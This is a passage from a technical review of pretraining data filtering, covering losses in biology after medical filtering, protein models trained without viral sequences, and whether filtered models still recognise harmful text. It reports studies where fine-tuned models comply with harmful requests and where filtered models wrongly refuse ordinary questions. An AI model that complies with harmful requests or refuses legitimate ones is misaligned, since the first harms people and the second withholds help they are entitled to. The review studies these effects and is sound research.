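Token filtering more than doubled both the medical loss and the biology loss. The ratio between them is almost the same as for document filtering, including at the three smaller sizes. The token filter was aggressive, hiding 20% of all tokens, while the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall would have hidden 9.2%. Glarou and Jaggi also removed tokens rather than masking their loss, which left gaps in sentences about other subjects. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a more precise setting might spare biology, but token filtering does not guarantee this.

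The last two methods add active suppression to document filtering. Unlearning modifies the finished model so that it handles medical text badly. DETER works during pretraining, where it follows every 50 ordinary steps with one that changes the weights to raise the loss on medical documents. This increased the medical loss a lot and the biology loss only slightly. Glarou and Jaggi divided the bioRxiv subjects into eight close to medicine, such as immunology and microbiology, and 18 others. At every model size, the added harm from suppression was greater in the eight close subjects.

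An unsuccessful version of DETER shows how much a general score can miss. Training keeps a running record of past changes to the weights, and this record influences the next change. DETER normally keeps separate records for pretraining and suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi used a single record for both in a model with 113 million parameters, its loss was 0.01 lower than the unfiltered model's on general text but 25.60 higher on biology abstracts from the 18 subjects further from medicine.

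A rise of 25.60 means that the model typically gave the correct next token about 130 billion times less probability. A model that treated all tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary as equally likely would have a loss of only 11.5, so this model was confidently wrong about biology text. It was less so about medical papers, where the loss rose by 10.99. The general text must have contained almost nothing like these abstracts, because a similar rise on just 0.1% of it would have raised its average loss by 0.026.

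Active suppression caused this collapse, not filtering, and nothing in the studies suggests that filtering alone could cause anything like it. But it is an extreme case of the same problem, because anyone who looked only at the general loss would have concluded that the model was slightly better than the unfiltered one.

### Loss and accuracy on the same biology questions

Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on MMLU's biology questions, but they measured accuracy. They first trained the models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions so that the models could handle the format. They report "no noticeable degradation" in the subjects they wanted to keep, but they write in the caption of the chart of these results that token filtering slightly reduced ability in biology and had no effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

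Both descriptions could be fair, because a slight fall in the chart could be chance or real damage. The chart uses the same 454 questions, which cannot reliably detect a fall of less than about 6 points.

Rathi and Radford's results may therefore differ from Glarou and Jaggi's mainly because of the measure used. Rathi and Radford's document filter flagged 18% of documents, and Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens. Both used FineWeb-Edu and similar definitions of medicine. The damage to biology was hard to see in accuracy but appeared in loss at every model size. Because the models and filters were not identical, only testing the same models on both measures would settle whether the measure explains the difference.

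Loss can show smaller changes than accuracy because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. For example, if a model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and filtering raises the loss on that answer by 0.44, the probability falls to 39%. If the lost probability is spread evenly over three wrong answers, the most likely of them rises from 20% to 27%. The model still chooses correctly, so its accuracy does not change. The same rise in loss would lower accuracy only on questions where the top two answers were already close, such as one where the model gave the correct answer 32% and a wrong one 30%.

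Loss can therefore reveal changes even in models that score near the bottom or top of a test. Rathi and Radford found that accuracy on these tests gave no signal for their smaller models because the models were too weak.

### Whether a rise in loss matters to users

Because loss is so sensitive, it also reflects changes that have little to do with usefulness, such as less familiarity with the style of scientific papers. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with further training, the filtered model with 521 million parameters was trained on about 120,000 tokens of medical papers, after which it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. But its loss on correct answers to medical questions was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's. The filtered model had apparently learned the style of medical papers without recovering the knowledge that the questions test.

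Filtering can also make a word less likely in every context. A model that has rarely seen the word "enzyme" will give it a low probability even in a sentence whose meaning it has understood. Shilov and colleagues therefore learn a correction for each trained model that makes particular tokens more or less likely in all contexts, and measure the model's loss with that correction applied. Any remaining increase in loss is more likely to reflect lost knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi describe no such correction for their exam questions, and they score only the correct answers. If filtering made every biology answer less likely, including the wrong ones, the loss would rise but the model might still rank the answers correctly. This could explain part of the 0.44 rise.

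Comparing models by their loss on text can also favour one kind of filter over another. A test of loss on tokens like the flagged ones measures almost directly what loss masking changes. Rathi and Radford say they added multiple-choice and open-ended questions for this reason.

An average also doesn't show which tokens the rise in loss comes from. A rise of 0.1 could mean that every token became about 10% less likely, which a user would hardly notice. It could also mean that one token in fifty, perhaps the name of an enzyme, became 150 times less likely, so the model would usually get that name wrong. Shilov and colleagues checked individual tokens in biology articles and found that their method raised the loss moderately on many tokens rather than enormously on a few. Roland and colleagues, who delete a separate part of the model for each removed subject, found the rise concentrated on a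 small number of specialised tokens. Both groups checked text on the filtered topic and used methods other than plain filtering, so it remains unknown how the rise is spread across tokens in harmless biology after plain filtering.

Rathi and Radford asked their chat models common open-ended health questions, and the responses show how much answers can vary at the same average loss. When asked how to treat a blood clot in an artery, the document-filtered model recommended anticoagulants, which is broadly right, though it added physical therapy. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it said that a cold typically occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. The model's average loss on medical papers was about that of an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, but a user could not predict from that figure which of the two questions it would get wrong.

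## Protein models trained without viral sequences

Protein language models are trained to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the rest of the sequence. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design new proteins. Some developers remove viral sequences from the training data so that a model anyone can download will be less useful for designing a dangerous virus.

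In the experiments on text, researchers had to decide which subjects count as close to medicine or biology. Researchers can measure the distance between two proteins without such decisions. A computer aligns the sequences and counts the positions with the same amino acid, so two proteins that match at 35 out of 100 positions have 35% identity. Related proteins usually match at fewer positions the longer ago they diverged from their common ancestor. The measure is imperfect, because distant relatives can have nearly the same shape with less than 30% identity.

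### Filters and test groups

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. They trained five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each for 150,000 steps. The data came from UniRef50, a public collection of about 50 million sequences in which one sequence represents each cluster of similar ones.

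The researchers compared unfiltered models with models trained on four filtered versions of the data. The filters are nested, so each one removes everything the narrower ones do.

| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Viral families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Viral families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
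| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses and their close non-viral relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The relatives in tier 0 are non-viral proteins that have at least 30% identity with a viral protein over most of their length. There are about 1.93 million of them, more than four times the number of viral sequences. Some probably came from viruses, since viruses can leave genes in their hosts' genomes, and databases list those genes under the host. These relatives are the near domain here, and unrelated non-viral proteins are the far domain.

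Maiwald and colleagues held out 5,161 viral sequences for testing, in five groups they call shells. Each shell contains the sequences that belong to one tier but not to the next narrower one, so the human-infecting shell leaves out the viruses on official biosecurity lists. The innermost shells are defined by two further tiers that the researchers used only for testing. Tier 4 covers human viruses on those lists, and tier 5 covers influenza A. They also held out 3,000 non-viral sequences. They removed training sequences that were at least 80% identical to a test sequence, so that a model could not do well by remembering a near-copy.

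The shells depend on which hosts a virus infects and on official lists, so they are not steps of increasing relatedness. Only the 30% rule for tier 0 uses sequence identity directly.

### Changes on viral and non-viral proteins

The table shows how much worse the filtered models did on viral proteins than unfiltered models of the same size. Loss means the same thing as it does for text, with amino acids in place of words. A model that gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would have a loss of 3.0.

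| Parameters | Viral loss, tier 1 | Viral loss, tier 0 | Viral mutation score, tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | +0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | +0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | +0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | +0.259 | −0.124 |

At the largest size, the tier-0 model typically assigns a 23% lower probability to the correct amino acid in a viral protein than the unfiltered model does. On the 3,000 non-viral proteins, the average loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size. The viral gap widens with size because the unfiltered models improve faster on viral proteins, which agrees with what Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, found in text.

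The mutation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities a model assigns to many mutations of a protein and the effects of those mutations measured in laboratory experiments. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the tier-1 model. On non-viral proteins, both models' scores rose by about 0.23.

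Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well the models' internal signals predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. With the tier-1 filter, precision on viral proteins fell by 1.7 percentage points at 650 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion. On non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.7 and 0.6 points. Removing viral sequences therefore preserved or slightly improved average performance on these harmless tasks.

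Some of the lost viral capability is collateral loss, because knowledge of viruses also has protective uses. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes how scientists used ESM-2 to predict which changes to the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein the virus would tolerate and which would benefit it. A model that predicts the effects of viral mutations badly is less useful for this work too.

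### One viral family accounts for most of the viral loss

The average over viral proteins hides large differences. For the 650-million-parameter model trained with the tier-1 filter, most of the increase came from a single shell.

| Shell | Test sequences | Rise in loss | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | +0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other eukaryote-infecting viruses | 1,472 | +0.027 | 6.2% |
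| Other human-infecting viruses | 1,461 | +0.361 | 81.6% |
| Viruses on biosecurity lists | 493 | +0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | +0.008 | 0.3% |

Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 78% of the third shell's total rise in the 3-billion-parameter model, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. They are also the family that the unfiltered models predict best. At the two largest model sizes, the tier-0 filter worsened predictions more for families that the unfiltered model predicted well. Filtering can do little harm where a model already predicted poorly, just as it hardly affects a text model's recall of facts it barely knew.

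The average also depends on the mix of test sequences. Maiwald and colleagues took similar numbers from each of the first three shells, although 70% of the viral sequences removed from training are in the first shell. If the test had the same mix as the removed data, the average rise would be at most about 0.07 instead of 0.125. Sampling the shells about equally makes it possible to see the loss in human viruses, which natural proportions would have diluted.

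### A loss among close relatives could disappear in the non-viral average

Maiwald and colleagues give no separate score for the non-viral relatives. An appendix reports how the 650-million-parameter models' losses changed during training, measured on 253,870 held-out sequences, of which 7,668 were viral. The tier-0 model's loss on viral sequences exceeded the unfiltered model's by 0.058 after 25,000 steps and by 0.147 after 150,000. Over the last 50,000 steps, viral loss fell by 0.037 for the unfiltered model and by 0.010 for the tier-0 model. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps, so a full training run would probably widen the gap further.

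The tier-0 model's non-viral loss stayed less than 0.006 above the unfiltered model's throughout, and ended only 0.002 above it. But this comparison counts the relatives as non-viral. They made up 3.9% of the non-viral training data. If they have the same share of the test data, and the loss on all other non-viral proteins did not change, the dilution formula gives

rise in loss among relatives = 0.002 / 0.039 = about 0.05

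This is about a third of the rise on viral proteins. The true figure could be higher, because improvement on unrelated proteins can hide a rise in loss on the relatives. The tier-1 model, which kept the relatives in its training data, had a loss on non-viral proteins 0.001 to 0.003 lower than the unfiltered model's. The tier-0 model trained about 5% more often on each remaining sequence, so it could plausibly have improved at least as much. If its loss on unrelated proteins fell by 0.002, its loss on the relatives could have risen by 0.10, about two thirds of the rise on viral proteins.

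The estimate for relatives is also uncertain because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. Different starting weights could easily make two runs differ by 0.002, which alone would shift the estimate by 0.05 in either direction.

They used an equivalence test, which showed that the non-viral change was within 0.02 of zero. But an average change of 0.02 could include a rise of 0.5 among the relatives, about three times the rise on viral proteins at this size. The measured change was much smaller than 0.02, so a rise that large is implausible for the relatives as a whole. It is still possible in the closest tenth of them, which make up only 0.4% of the non-viral data.

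Removing the relatives as well as the viruses raised viral loss by a further 0.036 at 650 million parameters and 0.086 at 3 billion, so the larger models had learned something about viral proteins from non-viral ones. The models would probably also do worse on held-out relatives, since the tier-0 filter removes the proteins most like them. The tier-1 filter should have a smaller effect, because the relatives stay in the data and greatly outnumber the viral sequences.

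When Maiwald and colleagues removed only the viral families that infect humans or eukaryotes, performance at 650 million parameters fell mainly on those families. Among the viral families that remained in training, the largest apparent losses were in those with few test sequences, so those averages are unreliable. This suggests that collateral loss shrinks quickly as proteins become less similar to the removed ones. But different viral families often have little recognisable similarity, so the result provides little evidence about proteins that closely resemble the removed ones.

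### Scoring relatives by their similarity to removed sequences

The held-out data should contain about 9,600 relatives, more than the number of viral sequences, so a separate score would need no new training. For safety reasons, Maiwald and colleagues have not released the models, so they would have to calculate the score themselves. They could group the non-viral test proteins by identity with the nearest viral sequence, for example below the 30% limit, 30–35%, 35–40% and above 40%.

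If loss rose only above 30%, the tier-0 filter would have harmed the model's performance only on the kinds of protein it removed. If loss also rose just below 30%, the harm would have spread to proteins that the filter left in the training data. Scoring the tier-1 model on the same groups would show how much of the rise comes from the missing viral sequences rather than their missing relatives, because that model trained on the relatives but not on viruses. A control model trained without 2.36 million randomly chosen sequences would show how much of the tier-0 result comes from having less varied data.

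The same grouping would be useful for the mutation experiments. With the tier-1 filter, the average score over the 186 non-viral experiments changed by less than 0.009 at every model size. If seven of those experiments involved close relatives of viral proteins, a drop of 0.1 in each would lower the average by only 0.004.

### Evo 2 and the missing unfiltered model

Evo 2 learns from DNA instead of proteins and predicts the next letter of a genome. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, the larger trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data so that the public model would not give people the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. They kept viruses that infect bacteria.

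The exclusion extended well beyond viruses that can infect human cells, to viruses of crops, fish and insects. Someone who studies plant disease could therefore lose useful predictions because of a measure aimed at human pathogens. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, describes the excluded viruses only as those that can infect human cells.

The filter seems to have had the intended effect. Evo 2 had high perplexity on the genomes of eukaryotic viruses, and its probabilities did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in the proteins of human viruses. When Brixi and colleagues prompted it with part of such a protein, its continuations were effectively random. But it was still competitive with the best comparable protein models on bacterial and human proteins. The Nature version of the paper, *Genome modelling and design across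 all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), also reports accurate predictions for mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

These comparisons show that the filtered Evo 2 is useful, but not how much better it would have been with viruses included. That would require a comparison with an unfiltered Evo 2, and the other models differ in design and training data. The poor viral scores are also hard to attribute entirely to the filter, because viral proteins are difficult to predict anyway. *Evaluating variant effect prediction across viruses* notes that viral biology and the available data may limit how well models perform. On 18 of the viral mutation experiments, even Maiwald and colleagues' largest unfiltered model scored only about 0.26, while the tier-0 model scored 0.14.

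The developers of ESM3-open, another protein model, removed viral data and some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents, according to *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Maiwald and colleagues cite results showing that this filtering substantially reduced the model's ability to predict viral mutations but changed its performance on non-viral proteins little. The non-viral result is again an average, and it doesn't show how the model performs on close relatives of the removed proteins.

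### How far the results apply to text

Protein models are a cleaner test of filtering than text models because each sequence is labeled with its organism. A filter based on those labels avoids the mistakes of text classifiers and doesn't remove harmless passages that share a document with harmful ones. The small changes in performance on non-viral proteins therefore don't show that text filters are equally harmless.

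Text and protein data may also differ in how much one subject teaches a model about another. After filtering, a text model may still learn facts about viruses from other kinds of text, but the patterns of a protein family occur mainly in that family. Biology articles also teach a text model ideas it needs for medicine and chemistry, as Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment suggested. Unrelated proteins have less in common, mostly general regularities such as which amino acids suit the inside of a folded protein. Filtering text could therefore cause losses further from the filtered topic than filtering proteins would, even if the text model recovers more individual facts.

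Protein models do not answer questions or refuse requests, so testing them cannot show whether a filtered assistant still recognises harmful material. Percent identity also has no direct equivalent for text, because two articles can explain the same fact without sharing a sentence.

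## Whether filtered models can still recognise harm

An assistant trained on filtered data still has to tell harmful requests and text from harmless ones. Filtering could weaken this ability because it removes many of the examples from which a model would learn the difference. Experiments with toxic language suggest that this happens. Experiments with medical text seem to contradict them, but most of the medical tests used an easier task.

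MMLU would not reveal such a loss. Its closest subject, moral scenarios, tests whether a model can tell if a character in a short scene does something obviously wrong. It does not test whether the model can recognise an abusive forum post or dangerous medical advice. A model could get worse at these judgements and still answer every law and chemistry question as well as before.

Content moderation depends on harm recognition, since platforms use language models to find abusive posts. Data filtering depends on it too. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a 7-billion-parameter model to score web pages for safety, so a model that recognises harm poorly would be a poor basis for the next filter. Refusal also depends on it, because developers train an assistant on a limited number of requests that it should refuse, and the assistant has to generalise to new ones. It helps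 people do harm if it generalises too narrowly, and refuses legitimate questions from people such as nurses and worried parents if it generalises too broadly.

### Toxicity filters lowered toxic output and recognition together

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered versions of C4, a cleaned set of web pages, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, computer code and medical papers. They scored each document with Perspective, a tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text obscene, insulting or threatening, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

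Each finished model was trained further on labelled examples from three datasets, then tested on whether it could recognise harm in new examples. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, ToxiGen covers subtle attacks on minority groups, and DynaHate contains hateful and harmless text designed over successive rounds to be difficult for classifiers. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

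To test the models' output, the researchers had every model continue each harmless prompt 25 times and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. The table gives results for C4, in percent.

| Filter | Documents kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Prompts with toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 49.6 |
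| None | 100 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 41.8 |
| Remove above 0.7 | 86 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 34.8 |
| Remove above 0.5 | 76 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 30.0 |
| Remove above 0.3 | 61 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 19.8 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model worse on all four recognition tests. On the last round of DynaHate, the model ranked the two texts wrongly 24% of the time, up from 16%, and so lost a quarter of its margin over guessing. It lost less than 1 point on ToxiGen, so a researcher who had used only that test would have concluded that filtering hardly affected recognition.

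The smaller differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is consistent. Longpre and colleagues tested six toxicity filters, including one based on a list of offensive words, on each collection. All 12 filtered models had a lower average recognition score than the unfiltered model, and the strictest threshold lowered the score most in both collections. The inverse filter also removed data, but it raised the score on every test. The losses remained after further training on thousands of labelled examples, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain them.

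The strict filters removed a lot of text, and that loss alone could make a model worse. Longpre and colleagues did not train a control model with text removed at random, but they did train models with whole sources removed from the Pile, which allows a similar comparison. Removing the medical papers (15% of the data) lowered the recognition score by only 0.2%, and removing academic papers (13%) left it unchanged. A toxicity filter that removed 9% of the data lowered the score by 1.0%, and removing the books, which were only 7% of the data but among the most toxic, lowered it by 1.3%. These are small differences between single models, but they suggest that the kind of text removed matters more than the amount.

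General tests showed some of the damage from filtering. With the strictest filter on C4, average performance on question-answering tests fell by 2.7%, compared with 5.2% for recognising harm. With the mildest filter, question-answering performance rose by 0.2%, while performance at recognising harm fell by 0.7%.

### Recognition can change while MMLU stays the same

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic data to a training set instead of filtering it out. They combined C4 with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. At each step, they trained two one-billion-parameter models with different random seeds.

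In the recognition test, each model was given four worked examples and asked whether a ToxiGen text was toxic. Human ratings determined the correct answers. Recognition improved steadily as the share of 4chan data grew. MMLU accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan and 31.4% with 25%, with a high of 32.8% in between. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have found almost no difference between the models trained with 0% and 25% 4chan data, even though the second was better at recognising toxic text.

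Adding toxic text to clean data is not quite the reverse of filtering. The models trained on more 4chan data also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion, and no control model trained on the same amount of harmless forum posts. Some of the improvement might come from training on more informal writing.

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations. When it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

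entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here, v is a direction of length 1, so the entanglement is 0 if the concept has a direction to itself and 1 if it shares one completely. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data started out more entangled than the others. With more examples, its entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity in nearly the same way as something unrelated, which would make toxicity harder to recognise.

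The evidence from the language models is weaker. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each attention head, one of the parallel units in a model's layers, to sort 8,960 ToxiGen texts into toxic and harmless. Average accuracy was only about 0.9 points higher for models trained with 25% 4chan data than for those trained without it, though the gain was larger among the most accurate heads.

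Better recognition also made the models easier to control. Li and colleagues used the most accurate heads to steer the model away from toxic output as it wrote. Without steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan had an average toxicity score of 49.5 out of 100, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. Weak steering cut its score to 16.3 but the clean model's only to 36.3, and the two had almost the same loss on ordinary web text. The advantage depended on the method, since the two models had similar scores, 37.6 and 39.3, after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers.

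### A model trained only on the safest text

Maini and colleagues tested how filtering affects refusals. They rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on all the pages and another only on those rated 0. After further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, both models refused nearly all such requests. The researchers then trained both on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals, and tested the models again.

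The model trained on all pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one trained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8%. Their average scores on nine standard benchmarks were 42.8% and 42.7%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the second model did not learn how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. Compliance fell to 33.6% when they added rewritten versions of the harmful pages that explained the risks, and to 20.0% when they also added examples of refusals and moral explanations.

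This is weaker evidence about recognition than the toxicity tests provide. A model may recognise a request as harmful and still comply, and the additional training could have made it refuse less often without affecting its ability to recognise harm. The 5-point difference is also uncertain. If the test used 400 requests, it would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The improvement from the rewritten pages does show that a developer can keep harmful subjects in the training data without keeping the original text.

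### Medical text after medical filtering

Rathi and Radford expected similar problems when they filtered out medicine, but found fewer. They trained probes on their models' activations to classify each token in a text as medical or not. Probes on the filtered models did only slightly worse than probes on the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew.

The researchers then trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions and answer general ones, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and tested it on new questions of both kinds.

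| Filter | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Token loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than general questions | Many |

The model trained with token removal was easier to control than the unfiltered one. It refused about twice as many of the health questions, so the unfiltered model can have refused at most about half of them, even after training on this exact task.

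The document-filtered model refused many general questions partly because it had to write out its refusals. When Rathi and Radford instead trained the models to refuse with a single special token, the document-filtered model refused few general questions and did only slightly worse overall than the unfiltered model. It evidently could distinguish most general questions from those it was supposed to refuse, but had trouble learning when to write a refusal.

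In a harder test, Rathi and Radford trained probes to distinguish between two kinds of medical papers, those on neurology and those on infectious disease. The document-filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered model, but the token-filtered models did substantially worse. They ran this test only on their smallest models, with 61 million parameters. The gap on the easier test closed as the models got larger, so this one might too.

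### Recognising unfamiliar text is easier than recognising harm

Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can separate medicine from other subjects because medical text is unfamiliar to it. The model can detect that a health question is unlike its training text without understanding the question. Toxic text lacks this signal because it consists largely of words that also appear in harmless sentences the model trained on.

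Their results fit this explanation well. The model trained with token removal saw the fewest medical words and refused health questions most reliably. Loss masking left the words in the input, and the advantage disappeared. Neurology and infectious disease are about equally unfamiliar to a token-filtered model, so it cannot use unfamiliarity to tell them apart, and performance at this task fell. Document filtering leaves medical passages in documents that are mostly about other things, and these may be enough for a model to learn the difference between two branches of medicine.

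The toxicity results fit this explanation less well. If filtered models struggled only because some harmful text contains no unfamiliar words, they should do worst on toxicity expressed in ordinary language. ToxiGen consists mostly of this kind, yet performance on it declined least in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. Perspective detects obscenity, insults and threats, so it may have left much of the subtle toxicity in the training data, and the models could still have learned to recognise it.

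The studies also used different filters. The toxicity studies removed or added whole documents, while the encouraging result for medicine came from removing single tokens. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model did no better than the unfiltered one at refusing the right questions. The apparent conflict between the toxicity and medicine results may therefore partly reflect the difference between document and token filters. An experiment that removed toxic text token by token could settle this.

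If the explanation is right, a filtered model should wrongly refuse harmless questions most often in the near domain, which for medical filtering is biology. Medical filtering raises the loss on biology text, so biology questions should also be partly unfamiliar to the model. Rathi and Radford could not detect this with their general questions, which came from a broad set of everyday instructions that excluded medical ones. A test with harmless biology questions would be more informative and would need no new pretraining.

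Detecting unfamiliar text is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants a model to refuse every question on a subject only needs it to detect the subject. But a pharmacy's AI assistant has to tell safe advice about medicines from dangerous advice, and both are about medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering does not allow such fine control within the filtered topic.

### Propensities and knowledge

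O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked well against knowledge of dangerous biology, but in the studies by Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, models trained on cleaner data were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters targeted different things. Propensities, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with a harmful request, require no precise knowledge, whereas a fact about a virus is precise and a model can learn it only from a small part of the training data. Filtering should therefore prevent a model from learning such facts, but a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to avoid it.

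They present this as speculation, and they could not test the part about propensities because their models had not been trained to follow instructions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers limited support, since adding text in pretraining changed models' propensities and only marginally affected their general capabilities. The studies that the hypothesis is meant to reconcile also differ in their filters, model sizes and tests. A fairer comparison would apply a toxicity filter and a biology filter to the same corpus and give all the models the same tests.

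Recognising harm can depend on judgement or on facts. A model needs a sense of tone and context to recognise contempt in a sentence, and it might learn this from many kinds of text, but it needs a specific fact to recognise that two medicines are dangerous together. If filtering is good at removing facts, it should also remove those a model needs to give a warning. This loss may be easier to repair than a loss of judgement, because filtered models could still use biology text supplied with a question. A test of harm recognition should therefore separate missing facts from missing judgement.

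### Pairing harmful and harmless items

In a test of whether a filtered model can recognise harm, the harmful and harmless items have to come from the same topic and use the same words as far as possible. If the test mixed dangerous medical advice with harmless cooking advice, a model trained on data without medical text could pass by flagging whatever looked unfamiliar.

A block of four items can do this. Suppose that each item recommends a normal dose of a common painkiller to someone.

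| | A six-year-old with flu | A healthy adult who has already taken the day's maximum of paracetamol |
|---|---|---|
| **Aspirin** | Harmful: can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness | Harmless |
| **Paracetamol** | Harmless | Harmful: an overdose |

Each medicine and each person appears once in a harmful item and once in a harmless one, so a model that flags every mention of aspirin, or of a child, is right only half the time.

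A more elaborate shortcut, in which a model scores each medicine and each person for unfamiliarity and adds the two scores, also doesn't work on the block. If the medicines score a and b and the people score c and d, the harmful items score a + c and b + d, and the harmless ones a + d and b + c. Both pairs have the same total, so one pair's scores lie between the other pair's or equal them. The AUC within the block is therefore always exactly 50%. Only a model that considers how the medicine and the person combine can do better.

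In practice, an item's unfamiliarity is not exactly the sum of the unfamiliarity of its words, because some combinations of words are rarer than others. A test therefore needs many blocks on different medicines, so that the rarer combinations are harmful in some blocks and harmless in others. Researchers can also measure each model's loss on the items. If the harmful items have a higher loss on average, unfamiliarity still partly indicates which items are harmful.

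For toxic language, a block could present each of two phrases in two contexts, once said by a teammate and once by a stranger. One phrase may be friendly from a teammate but threatening from a stranger, while the other may be harmless from a stranger but cruel from a teammate.

### Labels from outside the filter

The labels should not come from the classifier that filtered the data, because the test would then repeat that classifier's errors. Longpre and colleagues, for example, used Perspective both to filter documents and to judge the models' output. Any kind of toxic text that Perspective missed would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the output. Their recognition tests avoided this problem by using labels from separate datasets. Rathi and Radford's test of medical tokens still had the problem, because its text and labels came from the material they had used to train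 their filter.

Another language model's ratings are not necessarily reliable labels for testing whether a filtered model recognises harm. Maini and colleagues found that Llama models often rated harmless pages as highly dangerous. One rated an article about motorised sunglasses 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and radiation, apparently because the article opened with a joke about the sun destroying the earth. If that rating were used as the label, a model that correctly judged the article harmless would be marked as having missed a danger.

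For advice about medicines, two pharmacists could label each test item without seeing the filter's scores. Researchers should put the items the pharmacists disagree on in a separate group, because a model's answers to those items are weak evidence of its ability. They should not use any of the test items to choose the filter's threshold.

### Separate scores for misses and false alarms

A miss is a harmful item that the model accepts, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it flags. The two need separate scores because a model can reduce its misses simply by flagging more of everything. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, counting how often their models refused. A single summary is possible if it gives both errors equal weight:

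balanced accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false-alarm rate) / 2

A model that flags everything, nothing or items at random scores 50% on average. The AUC is a useful addition because it measures how well a model ranks the items regardless of the threshold for flagging them, but it does not show how the model behaves at the threshold users encounter.

Researchers should have the model classify the advice and test refusals separately, because a model that recognises a danger but answers anyway needs different training from one that does not recognise it. Li and colleagues' yes-or-no question with a few examples works for models that can follow the format. For weaker models, researchers can train a probe on some of the blocks and test it on the rest. The two sets should have no medicines in common, or the probe may learn the dangerous combinations from the training blocks and hide the capability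 lost to filtering.

### Supplying the missing facts

The second version of the test uses the same items but adds a short note with the relevant facts. For the painkillers, these could be that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children with viral infections, and that taking more than the daily maximum of paracetamol can damage the liver. All four items in the block get the same note, so its presence does not reveal the answer. The note contains only general facts, so the model still has to apply them to the person in question.

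For toxic language, the note would define what counts as toxic and explain any coded terms. The datasets that Longpre and colleagues used each define toxicity differently, so without a stated definition, a model may lose points for using a reasonable one that differs from the test's.

Suppose that a matched pair gives the following results, which are invented.

| Model and version | Misses | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
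|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no note | 20% | 10% | 85% |
| Filtered, no note | 10% | 50% | 70% |
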